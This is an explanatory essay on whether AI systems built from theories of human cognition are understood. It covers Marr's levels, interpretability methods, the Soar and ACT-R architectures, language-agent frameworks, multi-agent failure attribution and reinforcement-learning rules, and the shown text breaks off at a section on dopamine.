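# Cognitive science and AI: whether systems built from theories of human thinking are understood

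## What it means to build a theory of thinking into a machine, and to understand the result

Cognitive science is the study of how minds take in, store and use information. It emerged in the 1950s, the same decade as artificial intelligence (AI), and the two fields have exchanged ideas ever since. The founders of AI expected people to describe intelligence first and then build machines that simulated it. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which *Cajal’s legacy in the digital era* quotes, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

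Engineers often turn part of a theory of thinking into a program, let the program learn the rest from data, and end up with a system that works but that they can't fully explain. This leaves the question of how much of the system's behaviour the theory accounts for. A similar question arises in dog training. An owner says "sit", gives the dog a treat when it sits, and repeats this for a week. The owner knows the method completely, and it works. But the owner's hand also moved a little each time, so the dog may have learned to follow the hand and ignore the word. The owner can't tell which cue the dog learned from the method alone, and has to test it by saying the word with both hands in their pockets.

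### Networks, training and language models

Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that turn numbers (the brightness of each dot in a photograph, say) into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's output for a given input depends on its parameters, also called weights. These are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each value in one layer affects the values in the next. Programmers don't set them by hand. Instead, a training procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output are called activations. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training stops.

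A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text, and nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a transformer processes text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". It turns each token into a list of numbers, which one can think of as the token's possible meanings. Layers of "attention" then mix in information from elsewhere in the passage. The list for "bat" may start with traces of both sport and animals, then lose the animal part if "baseball" appeared earlier. Finally, the model gives a probability for each possible next token. Training on prediction alone turned out to produce models that can do a wide range of other tasks. Developers then train them further to follow instructions,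 match the preferences of human raters, or write out reasoning before an answer.

### Five routes from a theory to a system

A cognitive theory can meet an AI system in five ways, and each leaves the designer knowing something different.

1. *Hand-written rules.* Programmers write the theory down as explicit instructions. Soar, a model of human problem solving from the 1980s, works this way: it stores symbols in memories that its designers laid out, and manipulates them by rule. The designer knows the rules and can trace an action back to the ones that produced it, though thousands of rules may still combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
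2. *A learning rule.* The theory describes how experience changes behaviour, and the program changes itself accordingly. In reinforcement learning the system tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat what paid off. The designer knows what earns a reward and how the system adjusts. What the system has learned to do in order to earn it is another matter, as with the dog.
3. *An architecture.* Here the theory supplies the layout: which parts exist and what passes between them. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small filter at every position, take their key idea from the primate visual system, according to *The Computational Lens* (2023). The designer knows the floor plan. A part with the label "memory" may still end up, after training, doing some other job.
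4. *Training data.* Records of how people behaved in experiments become the examples that a network learns to reproduce. Theory has shaped which experiments psychologists ran and what they wrote down. The designer knows the data and how closely the network matches them, and very little about how it manages the match.
5. *A description after the fact.* Nobody builds the theory in. Researchers take a finished network and ask whether the theory fits it. Psychologists hold, for instance, that a mind which handles several objects at once will sometimes mix up their features, and report a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe models with image input making the same kind of mistake, more often where the objects' features invite confusion. The theory gives the designer no knowledge in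 advance, only a hypothesis to check.

Real systems combine approaches, so it takes some care to say which part of a system's behaviour any one theory explains. A network can, for example, have a brain-inspired layout, train first on text that people wrote, and then learn by reward.

### Marr's three levels, and a till

The standard vocabulary for describing what we know about such a system comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of understanding and used a supermarket till to explain them.

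The computational level covers what the till computes and why. The till adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect four things: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them in one, and returning an item refunds its price. Mathematically, these conditions define addition.

The algorithmic level covers how the till represents numbers and what steps it takes. A till that uses decimal digits adds prices of 2.75 and 1.48 one column at a time, starting from the right. Five and eight make thirteen, so it records 3 and carries 1. Seven, four and the carried 1 make twelve, so it records 2 and carries 1. Two, one and the carried 1 make four, which gives a total of 4.23. A till that works in binary reaches the same total by different steps.

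The implementation level describes what physically carries out the algorithm. A till uses wires and transistors, but a child can run the same algorithm with a pencil.

Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A shopper who knows that a till adds prices can predict every bill without knowing whether the till works in binary, and an engineer could trace every wire in it without learning why shops need totals. Marr came to this view after being disappointed by his own work. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory device for motor skills. Even if that was right, he later wrote, it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. Physiologists had likewise found brain cells that respond to hands, but this did not enable anyone to program a hand detector. Marr thought that anyone who really understood how such abilities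 work should be able to program them.

The converse fails, and that is the whole difficulty. Engineers today can train a hand detector without knowing the answer Marr was after.

Keller and Eisenmann point out that people understand a language model's chips very well, that its software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that developers choose its training objective. Yet capabilities keep appearing that nobody predicted from these three levels. Ku and colleagues place the gap in understanding at the algorithmic level, because training, not a programmer, produces the algorithm. The two accounts use "algorithm" differently: for Keller and Eisenmann it is the matrix multiplications, and for Ku and colleagues it is the procedure the model learns in training. Similarly, a person can know exactly how a spreadsheet program evaluates cells without knowing what a stranger's workbook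 is for. The matrix multiplications are like the evaluation rule, and the learned procedure is like the workbook, which nobody has read. Ku and colleagues concede, however, that the line between algorithm and implementation blurs in neural networks.

### Knowing the recipe and knowing the result

A designer may understand a network's architecture and training procedure without understanding the procedure that training produced. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) illustrate this with an image recogniser in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is stored in millions of weights. Even though anyone can print the weights and inspect every activation, nobody can explain in terms a person could follow how the network tells a cat from a dog.

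Lillicrap and Kording explain understanding in terms of compression. They hold that people understand a system when they have a short description of it that still works. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, although people have long written instruction books for it. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks which deal with the everyday world are more like Go, because the world is full of facts that follow from no rule, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them. They advise studying how networks and brains learn, and expecting less from studying what they have learned.

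Marr was more hopeful because he expected complex systems in general to have descriptions at a level of their own, just as we describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than particle by particle. Lillicrap and Kording answer that gas particles are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces from as far back as birth.

Some later evidence favours Marr. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for much of training, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at that point, as we would expect if a short procedure had replaced many stored answers. Where that happens, researchers have a compact procedure to find, but it may not happen for every skill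 of a large language model. The paper describes the search for such procedures as a field with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

### Three tests of understanding, and the tools for them

People can easily feel that they understand something when they don't, so it helps to test understanding by what a person can do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts a view from the philosophy of causation, in which explaining something means finding what made the difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and gaining some control over it. These three abilities can serve as tests of whether someone understands an AI system.

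- *Prediction.* Can someone who holds the explanation forecast the system's behaviour in new conditions?
- *Internal causes.* Can they point to the states inside the system that produce the behaviour?
- *Intended change.* Can they use the explanation to alter that behaviour, and get the alteration they wanted?

An explanation can pass one of these tests without addressing the others. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. They had the language model GPT-4 count the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number people write less often. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the exact figures matter less than the fact that the researchers derived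 the prediction from the training objective alone. Their explanation clearly passes the first test but doesn't address the second, because nobody had looked inside the model.

Developers also often change a model's behavior without being able to explain it. When asked outright whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 gave a cautious reply and advised against stereotyping, which is presumably what its developers wanted from further training. Ku and colleagues also describe an indirect test, in which the model had to assign each word in a list to either "Julia" or "Ben". It often assigned home, parent and wedding to Julia, and office, management and salary to Ben. The training had changed the model's answer to the direct question without removing the association.

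Two of the three main tools researchers use to study a network's internals are probes and ablation. A *probe* is a small model trained to read some fact off a network's activations, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Ku and colleagues insist that whether the network uses it is a separate question. *Ablation* means removing or overwriting part of the network and measuring what gets worse. This shows that the part matters, but not necessarily what it does.

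*Causal intervention* is a stricter test of an explanation. The researcher sets an internal state to a chosen value and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Geiger and colleagues use a network small enough to follow by hand, with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. The proposed explanation is that the network checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. On 0, 0, 0, 0 both pairs match, so the output is 1. The researcher then runs the network on 0, 0, 0, 1, where the second pair does not match, and saves the activations that supposedly record the second check. Next, the researcher runs 0, 0, 0, 0 again with the saved activations pasted in. The inputs are all still 0, but the explanation now predicts an output of 0. If that happens, and every other swap of this kind also comes out as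 predicted, the explanation has captured how the network gets its answers.

The outputs alone could not have shown this, because a rival explanation, that the network counts the ones and outputs 1 when the count is even, gives the same answers on all sixteen possible inputs. The swap, which researchers call activation patching, distinguishes the two explanations. This is far harder to do on a network with billions of parameters, and whether the method can keep up as AI becomes more capable is an open question.

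### How much AI owes to the study of minds

If AI's main ideas came from psychology and neuroscience, those sciences might already explain much of what the systems do. It is easy to argue that many of them did. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* traces the perceptron, Rosenblatt's early neural network, to earlier work on the brain by McCulloch and Pitts and by Hebb. It also credits psychologists and computer scientists jointly with backpropagation, the method that calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. *The Computational Lens* adds that animal learning inspired reinforcement learning, and that human attention and memory inspired later designs.

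*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* argues that AI owes considerably less to research on the mind and brain than it may appear. Convolutional networks owe something to signal processing as well as to vision research. Reinforcement learning has deep roots in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, and the link to the brain chemical dopamine came later. Nobody derived the transformer's attention from the brain circuits that its name might suggest. If it shares little with human attention beyond the name, we cannot reliably use findings about people to understand the transformer.

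Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* that AI also inherited psychology's weaknesses. On their account, reinforcement learning got its neglect of internal structure from behaviourism, which studied only stimulus and response, and deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) got its opaque representations from the cognitive psychology that followed. This history seems too neat, because reinforcement learning also came partly from control theory. And millions of parameters that nobody chose would be opaque whatever theory inspired the network. But Eponon and colleagues are right that a reward specifies an outcome and leaves open how the system reaches it.

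In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) thinks that modeling AI on our own minds has mostly been a mistake. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge finders with deep networks. Sutton argues that each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while general methods kept improving as computation got cheaper. He concludes that "building in how we think we think" eventually fails. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that engineers should build in only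 the methods that can discover them, namely search and learning.

Sutton's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. It counts against the first of the five routes, hand-written rules, and against architectures that contain a lot of specific knowledge. It hardly applies to learning rules, and Sutton allows that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few other built-in assumptions. It also doesn't refute the psychologist Tom Griffiths's defence of studying minds in *Aerodynamics For Cognition* (2017). Griffiths argues that birds and jets both have to obey aerodynamics, so one can learn aerodynamics from wings even if nobody builds a jet by copying a bird. In Marr's terms, he wants to borrow at the computational level, the statement of the problem, whereas the failures Sutton describes mostly involve people who borrowed solutions.

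Results since 2019 have tended to support Sutton but have not settled the matter. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that until recently only models with built-in symbols could reproduce the assumptions that steer human learners towards some conclusions and away from others, and that large language models now challenge that view. The same paper takes these models' need for enormous amounts of data as a sign that they lack human-like assumptions. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) consider current models still unable to learn as humans do, and propose an architecture inspired by human and animal cognition.

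A designer who borrows a theory of thinking may mistake it for an explanation of the system and skip the three tests, because the theory names the parts and the system works. Taking inspiration from the brain doesn't prevent this mistake. *The New Associationism* (2026) observes that neural networks, though they differ from brains, are more directly inspired by them than the older symbol-based programs are. Yet the older programs are the ones whose rules a designer can read. If Sutton is right, the problem is different and probably larger. The most successful systems would be ones whose contents nobody wrote, so there would be no borrowed theory to be wrong about, and people could learn about those contents only by studying the systems after training.

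## Soar, ACT-R and the language agents modelled on them

Before large networks became dominant, researchers who wanted to build a theory of thinking into a machine usually wrote the theory as a program. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon did so in 1957 with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they intended to solve problems in many fields the way people do. Newell et al. (1958) argued that problem solving had seemed mysterious because nobody understood how a sequence of simple processes could solve a hard problem. A program that solves problems using only simple processes removes that mystery.

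This argument shows that simple processes are enough to solve problems, but not that people use the same ones. Showing that requires comparing the program with a person. In 1958 Newell et al. couldn't yet do so in detail, because psychologists had given their subjects somewhat different problems from the ones the program could handle. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described GPS at the end of that year.

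### Three discs, seven moves

GPS used a method that Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis. It found the most important difference between the present situation and the goal, then looked for an action that would remove it. According to *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*, GPS worked recursively, so if something prevented the action, removing that obstacle became a new problem to solve in the same way. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, repeats Newell and Simon's everyday example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can remove. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop.

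The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates means-ends analysis. Three discs sit on peg A, with the largest (disc 3) at the bottom and the smallest (disc 1) on top. The player must move them all to peg C, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, so the puzzle has 27 possible states.

1. *Disc 1 to C.* The biggest difference is that disc 3 isn't on C. Disc 2 lies on top of it, so the program sets a subgoal of moving disc 2 to B. Disc 1 lies on top of disc 2, so the program sets a further subgoal of moving disc 1 out of the way, and this it can do at once.
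2. *Disc 2 to B.* Nothing lies on disc 2 any more.
3. *Disc 1 to B.* Disc 3 is free, but it can't go on top of disc 1, which now occupies C.
4. *Disc 3 to C.*
5. *Disc 1 to A.* The biggest remaining difference is disc 2, and disc 1 is on top of it again.
6. *Disc 2 to C.*
7. *Disc 1 to C.*

The third move takes a disc off the peg where it has to end up, because doing so serves the subgoal. A program that always chose the state most like the goal would not make this move, and Anderson notes that people are also very reluctant to take steps that seem to lead away from a goal.

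Newell and Simon tested the theory by asking people to think aloud as they worked, then comparing what they said and did with the program's steps. One person Anderson quotes, faced with a four-disc version, reasoned that disc 4 had to go to the third peg but disc 3 was in the way, so disc 3 had to go to the second peg, where disc 1 was in the way. This reasoning closely follows means-ends analysis. Response times, which don't depend on speech, also fit the theory, since people take longer over a move when they have to set more subgoals before making it.

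Anderson thinks that such an analysis can predict nearly every move a person makes in a long episode, which would be a strong result on the test of prediction. But he calls how to score the fit a "sore point". People take different paths, and one person may solve the same puzzle differently on two occasions. Researchers could write a separate model for each person, but then it would be unclear what the theory implies about people in general.

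### Soar's decision cycle

Newell and Simon wrote their models as production rules, which pair a condition with an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces Newell and Simon's thermostat example. If the temperature is below 70 degrees Fahrenheit and the furnace is off, the thermostat turns it on. If the temperature is above 72 and the furnace is on, the thermostat turns it off. If the temperature is below 32, the thermostat calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater. Anyone can read and change these rules, and a person who replaces 70 with 65 knows how this will affect the room.

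At 31 degrees with the furnace off, however, the conditions of two rules hold at once, and the rules alone don't determine which one goes first. A cognitive architecture provides a way to choose between them, along with memories and a link to the outside world. The architecture is a set of memories and processes that stays the same from task to task while the rules and facts inside it change.

Soar, one of the best-known architectures, has a working memory for the current situation and three long-term memories: procedural for rules, semantic for facts, and episodic for past experience. It runs in a repeating cycle, which *CogRec* (2025) divides into five phases: input, propose, select, apply and output. Suppose Soar has rules for the legal moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no advice about which moves are good. At the start of the three-disc puzzle, the cycle would run like this.

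- *Input* puts the positions of the discs into working memory.
- *Propose* finds two legal moves, disc 1 to B and disc 1 to C.
- *Select* looks for a reason to prefer one of them and finds none. Soar calls this an impasse. It opens a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to settle the choice, and runs the same cycle there. It might, for instance, try out each move on an internal copy of the puzzle and find that C leads to a shorter solution.
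- *Apply* carries out the chosen move, and *output* sends it to a screen or a robot arm.

Soar then learns from the impasse. It traces which items in working memory led to the answer and writes a new rule, called a chunk, with those items as the condition and the answer as the action. When the same situation comes up again, the chunk fires and no impasse occurs.

Soar also labels its impasses by type. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists ties between options, conflicts, rejections and missing choices. A person reading the record can therefore see what kind of impasse Soar reached and which rule resulted. To test whether that rule matters, they can delete it and run the program again. So a Soar program, at least a small one, passes all three tests of understanding fairly easily.

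### ACT-R's memory equations

ACT-R, the other leading architecture, has much the same layout as Soar but a different purpose. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that Soar's developers mainly wanted to build capable AI agents, while ACT-R's developers mainly wanted to model human behaviour, including its slowness and mistakes. ACT-R's working memory consists of a few buffers that each hold one small bundle of information, and selecting and applying one rule takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated human time. The model's other knowledge is stored in long-term memory, and attempts to retrieve it may fail.

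Each stored fact has an activation, a number that determines how likely and how fast retrieval is. Anderson et al. (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, give the equation for its main component, base-level activation:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the time since one past use of the fact, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers normally set at 0.5. Suppose a person heard a new colleague's name 100 seconds ago and again 25 seconds ago. With d at 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. The older use contributes 1/10, or 0.1, and the newer one 1/5, or 0.2. Their sum is 0.3, and its natural logarithm is about −1.20.

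A second equation turns activation into a chance of recall:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

A is the total activation, τ is the threshold it has to exceed, and s is the amount of random noise, typically about 0.4. If nothing in the current context boosts the name's activation, A equals B. With a threshold of −1.5 and s at 0.4, A is 0.30 above the threshold, and the formula gives a 68% chance of recalling the name. Five minutes later, without another reminder, the two uses are 400 and 325 seconds old, the activation has dropped to −2.25, and the chance is 13%.

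The equation for B has a rationale at what Marr called the computational level. Anderson and his colleague Lael Schooler studied how often items recur in the world. They found that the formula tracks the odds that someone will need an item again, given when it came up before. On this view forgetting is sensible, because memory keeps within reach what a person is likely to need.

ACT-R has also predicted experimental data well. In one experiment, people spent ten days practising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some of the people and places appeared in one sentence, others in three. In ACT-R, the activation that "hippie" provides is divided among all the facts connected with it, so recognition should be slower when there are more connections. Practice should make recognition faster for all the sentences. Both effects occurred, and the predictions correlated with the measured times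 at 0.986. Anderson et al. had to estimate two numbers to convert activations into milliseconds, but the correlation doesn't depend on either.

Laird points out that in both architectures, activation values influence what the agent remembers, but its rules can't inspect them. The agent can only infer them, for instance from how long a retrieval took. This seems psychologically accurate, since people can't look up the strength of a memory either. A researcher, however, can print every value, change one, and work out the effect beforehand. For example, if d were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the chance of recalling the colleague's name after the first interval would be 93%.

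### Where readable models stop explaining

That last calculation also shows a weakness. A small change in one parameter raised the prediction from 68% to 93%, and moving the threshold from −1.5 to −1 would have lowered it to 38%. A modeller who can choose these values after seeing the data can fit many different results, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model. Anderson et al. report that the decay rate and the noise stay within a narrow range across models, but that the threshold and the factor that sets retrieval time have varied substantially. They did find a relation between those two, which removes some of the freedom in choosing them.

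*Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial written from an outsider's perspective, says that no single text completely defines the architecture and that important details, such as the treatment of decay, change from source to source without explanation. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter built an ACT-R model of people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 subtasks. The model matched the human learning curve well for the first four trials, but they had to modify its retention equation before its predictions matched the data on forgetting. It takes new data to find out whether a change like this is a discovery about memory or just a way to fit the existing data.

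Hand-written knowledge causes more trouble than parameters do. Ruiz and Newell (1989), in *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, used Soar to explain how people get better at the five-disc puzzle. The three people they had recorded all started with guided trial and error. Two of them, RN and AS, suddenly switched to the efficient strategy of moving the largest disc first and clearing its path, but the third, PD, never did. Ruiz and Newell noticed that RN and AS talked about or experimented with small towers within the big one, and proposed that seeing a stack of discs as a movable unit triggers the switch. Their model improved in the same way once it could detect these small towers.

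But Ruiz and Newell say plainly that they added by hand the rules for seeing small towers, at the point where each person had begun to see them. They also report writing three special-case rules to reproduce things the theory didn't cover, including one that halted the simulation of AS midway through her first attempt, because AS had given up there. The model does explain how noticing a small tower could turn into a new strategy. It explains much less about why RN noticed and PD didn't, which is what a teacher would most like to know.

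Sumers and colleagues think AI researchers lost interest in these architectures in large part because people had to write the knowledge by hand. The architectures need many rules in advance and only work in domains that people can describe in logical terms, so they are poorly suited to a kitchen or a conversation.

Adding enough rules for the model to cover a kitchen creates a different difficulty, Bonini's paradox. As a model of a complicated thing becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is about as puzzling as the thing itself. The paradox is named after Charles Bonini, a business-school professor who built a computer simulation of a firm in the early 1960s. A thousand rules make 499,500 pairs, and any pair might interact. A researcher can still read each rule and trace why the program did what it did, but may have to run it to find out what it will do in a new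 situation.

Large models are still useful despite the paradox. A researcher can stop a simulated firm, change one department and start it again, which no one can do with a real firm. But the paradox does mean that someone can read every part of a model without understanding the whole.

### The same diagram with a language model inside

A language agent is a program that connects a language model to an environment and lets it act there, for example by searching the web or running code. By 2023 engineers had built many such agents, each described in its own terms. Sumers and colleagues proposed a common framework, Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), and based its structure on architectures like Soar.

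They justify the borrowing with an analogy. A production rule replaces one piece of text with another. A language model extends a text such as "I went to the", perhaps with "market" or "beach". So one can think of the model as an enormous collection of production rules, each with a probability attached. If architectures could turn a collection of rules into an agent, perhaps they could do the same for a language model.

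CoALA keeps Soar's memories and decision loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) equates working memory with the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) summarises the loop as propose, evaluate, select and execute. An agent's actions may be external, such as sending an email, or internal, such as looking something up in its own memory. A person can read much more of some parts than of others.

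| Part | In Soar | In a language agent | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Symbols for the current situation | Text in the context window | Yes, in both |
| Semantic memory | Stored facts | Documents and databases, plus whatever the model learned in training | The stored text, yes; the training, no |
| Episodic memory | Records of past behaviour | Logs of past sessions | Yes, in both |
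| Procedural memory | If-then rules | The agent's code and prompts, plus the model's parameters | Rules, code and prompts, yes; parameters, no |
| Choice of action | Stated preferences between options | Usually the model's output | In Soar, yes; in the agent, only the result |

Suppose a customer tells a shop's complaints agent that a kettle arrived broken. The agent retrieves the returns policy, the customer's last three messages and the order record, then offers a refund instead of a replacement. A manager can read all the retrieved text and see the decision, but why that text led to a refund depends on the model's billions of parameters. The agent may add an explanation, but the same model generates it, and it might not describe what caused the choice.

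Sumers and colleagues name opacity as the main disadvantage of language models compared with production systems, and add that randomness makes the models even harder to analyse and control. They accept these drawbacks because training on a large part of the internet gives the models the everyday knowledge that nobody managed to write down as rules.

The exchange also loses Soar's impasses, which they emphasise less. When Soar has no basis for a choice, it stops, records an impasse and works on it. A language model will usually produce an answer anyway. A programmer can instruct the model to report doubt, or add a check to the loop, but neither is part of the diagram. "Working memory" has also changed its meaning. ACT-R's few small buffers represent a claim about human limits, and Laird observes that Soar, whose working memory has no size limit, is already less suited to modelling how people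 manage short-term memory. A context window that can hold a whole book is even less like human short-term memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* seems right to call CoALA a design language. It helps people describe an agent and spot a missing part, but it gives them little reason to expect the agent to think as the psychological theory would predict.

Some engineers reverse the arrangement and put Soar in charge of the language model. *CogRec*, a product recommender, runs Soar's ordinary cycle and queries a language model only when Soar reaches an impasse. Soar then stores the answer as a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) goes further and uses language models to generate Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Both approaches address the old problem of having to write everything by hand, and both produce rules that a person can inspect. But a person can't inspect how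 the model produced a given rule, and a bad rule may persist. Ruiz and Newell noted in 1989 that Soar had no ready-made procedure for handling faulty chunks and had to detect and override them by further problem solving. It would be sensible to check rules from a language model before Soar makes them permanent.

### Finding the step that went wrong

If understanding an agent's parts were enough to understand the agent, its failures should be easy to explain. The designer would read the log, find the part that went wrong and fix it. Two studies from 2025 examined how well this works for multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles pass messages to one another.

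In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators read 150 logs closely and classify the failures. The annotators identified 14 kinds in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another had told it; and poor checking of the finished work. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label more than 1,600 logs from seven systems with the same categories. They also tried to improve ChatDev, a simulated software company in which language models fill the roles. Clarifying the roles and rearranging the agents raised the share of correct programs, but it stayed below half on the researchers' own set of programming tasks.

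Their categories describe types of failure, but to repair a particular failure, a designer needs to know where it started. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The decisive step was the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They then asked language models to identify the same agent and step from the log. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

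Zhang and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which much stronger ones have since replaced, and the scores measure how well models read logs, not how well people do. Better models won't remove the difficulty entirely, because a failure can be preventable at more than one step. Suppose the shop described earlier now uses four agents, and a customer asks for a replacement kettle by Friday. A planner summarises the request as "broken kettle, wants to return it". A researcher looks up the returns policy, a writer drafts a refund offer, and a checker confirms that the offer follows the policy. Every agent except the planner did its job properly on the information it had. By Zhang and colleagues' definition the planner is responsible, because its summary is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the outcome. But a checker that read the original message would have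 saved it too, and a designer might reasonably prefer to fix that.

The definition also covers what would have happened otherwise, which a log doesn't record. To check this, the designer has to correct the planner's summary and run the rest again. Language models are partly random, so one successful rerun is weak evidence, and the designer has to compare many reruns with the correction against many without it.

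Defenders of modular agents have a good case when they reply that this experiment is at least possible. Anyone can read the planner's one-sentence summary, replace it and watch what the other agents do. In a single large network, the corresponding information may not exist in one place, and if it does, it is a pattern of activations that researchers have to find and interpret before they can replace it. The high agreement among Cemri and colleagues' annotators also suggests that people who read these logs interpret them in much the same way. A manager who has to find out why a customer got a refund would find the log much more useful than the network's parameters.

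Some engineers want a stricter record than a series of messages. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (Anantharangachar, 2026) proposes a system that represents a solution as explicit states and operators, much as Newell and Simon did, and checks conditions before and after each step. A person can replay the sequence and see which stage failed. In Anantharangachar's own tests, the system reliably picked a suitable type of theorem for a problem. Most failures came later, when it had to construct the states and satisfy the conditions. Because one researcher tested his own design on mathematical tasks, the results are weak evidence that the approach would work for a shop or a software company. They do show that a modular system can locate the stage of a failure without asking another language model to guess.

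The defenders' reply holds for what passes between the modules but not for what happens inside them, and the boundary between the two can move. Engineers split a task among a planner, a researcher, a writer and a checker partly because no single call to a model could do all of it reliably. As models improve, one call can do more, and engineers who want a cheaper or faster agent have a reason to merge the roles. The merged agent might handle the kettle better than the four did, but there would be no planner's summary to read.

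## From animal conditioning to AlphaZero

Soar's designers wrote its knowledge and could read it. In reinforcement learning, which developers now also use on language models, designers write only the rule by which a system changes with experience. That rule comes partly from a theory of how animals learn that a bell signals food. It fits on a single line, and programs trained on the same principle play chess and Go better than any person. These programs are a good test of how much understanding a learning rule helps explain what it produces.

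### Learning from surprise

In 1972 the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how an animal learns that one event predicts another. On their account an animal learns when an outcome surprises it, and it learns in proportion to the surprise:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes on one trial. λ is the strength the outcome can support, say 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the sum of the predictions from every cue present. α and β reflect how noticeable the cue and the outcome are, and their product works as a learning rate.

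Suppose a dog hears a bell before each meal, and αβ is 0.3.

1. On the first trial the bell predicts nothing, so the error is 1 and V rises by 0.3, to 0.30.
2. On the second trial the error is 0.70. V rises by 0.21, to 0.51.
3. On the third trial the error is 0.49. V rises by 0.147, to about 0.66.

The dog learns less from each meal than from the one before. The rule also explains blocking, an experimental result that the psychologist Leon Kamin had found in the 1960s. If the bell already predicts the food perfectly and the owner starts switching on a light along with the bell, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the dog learns nothing about the light. If animals learned to associate whatever occurs together, the dog would learn about the light too.

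Rescorla and Wagner treated a whole trial as one event, so their rule can't describe how a prediction develops between the bell and the food. In the 1980s Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, the later author of *The Bitter Lesson*, dealt with this by comparing each prediction with the next one. Their temporal-difference error is the reward, plus the discounted value of the next moment, minus the value of the current one:

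δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here V is the total reward the learner expects from that moment on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a bell rings, then a light comes on, then food arrives. The bell has a value of 0.2, the light has a value of 0.8, no food comes between them, and γ is 0.9. When the light comes on, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bell's value rises to 0.252 before the dog gets any food. In the same way, a chess player can learn that a position was bad when the next one looks worse, before losing the game.

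### Dopamine, and doubts about it

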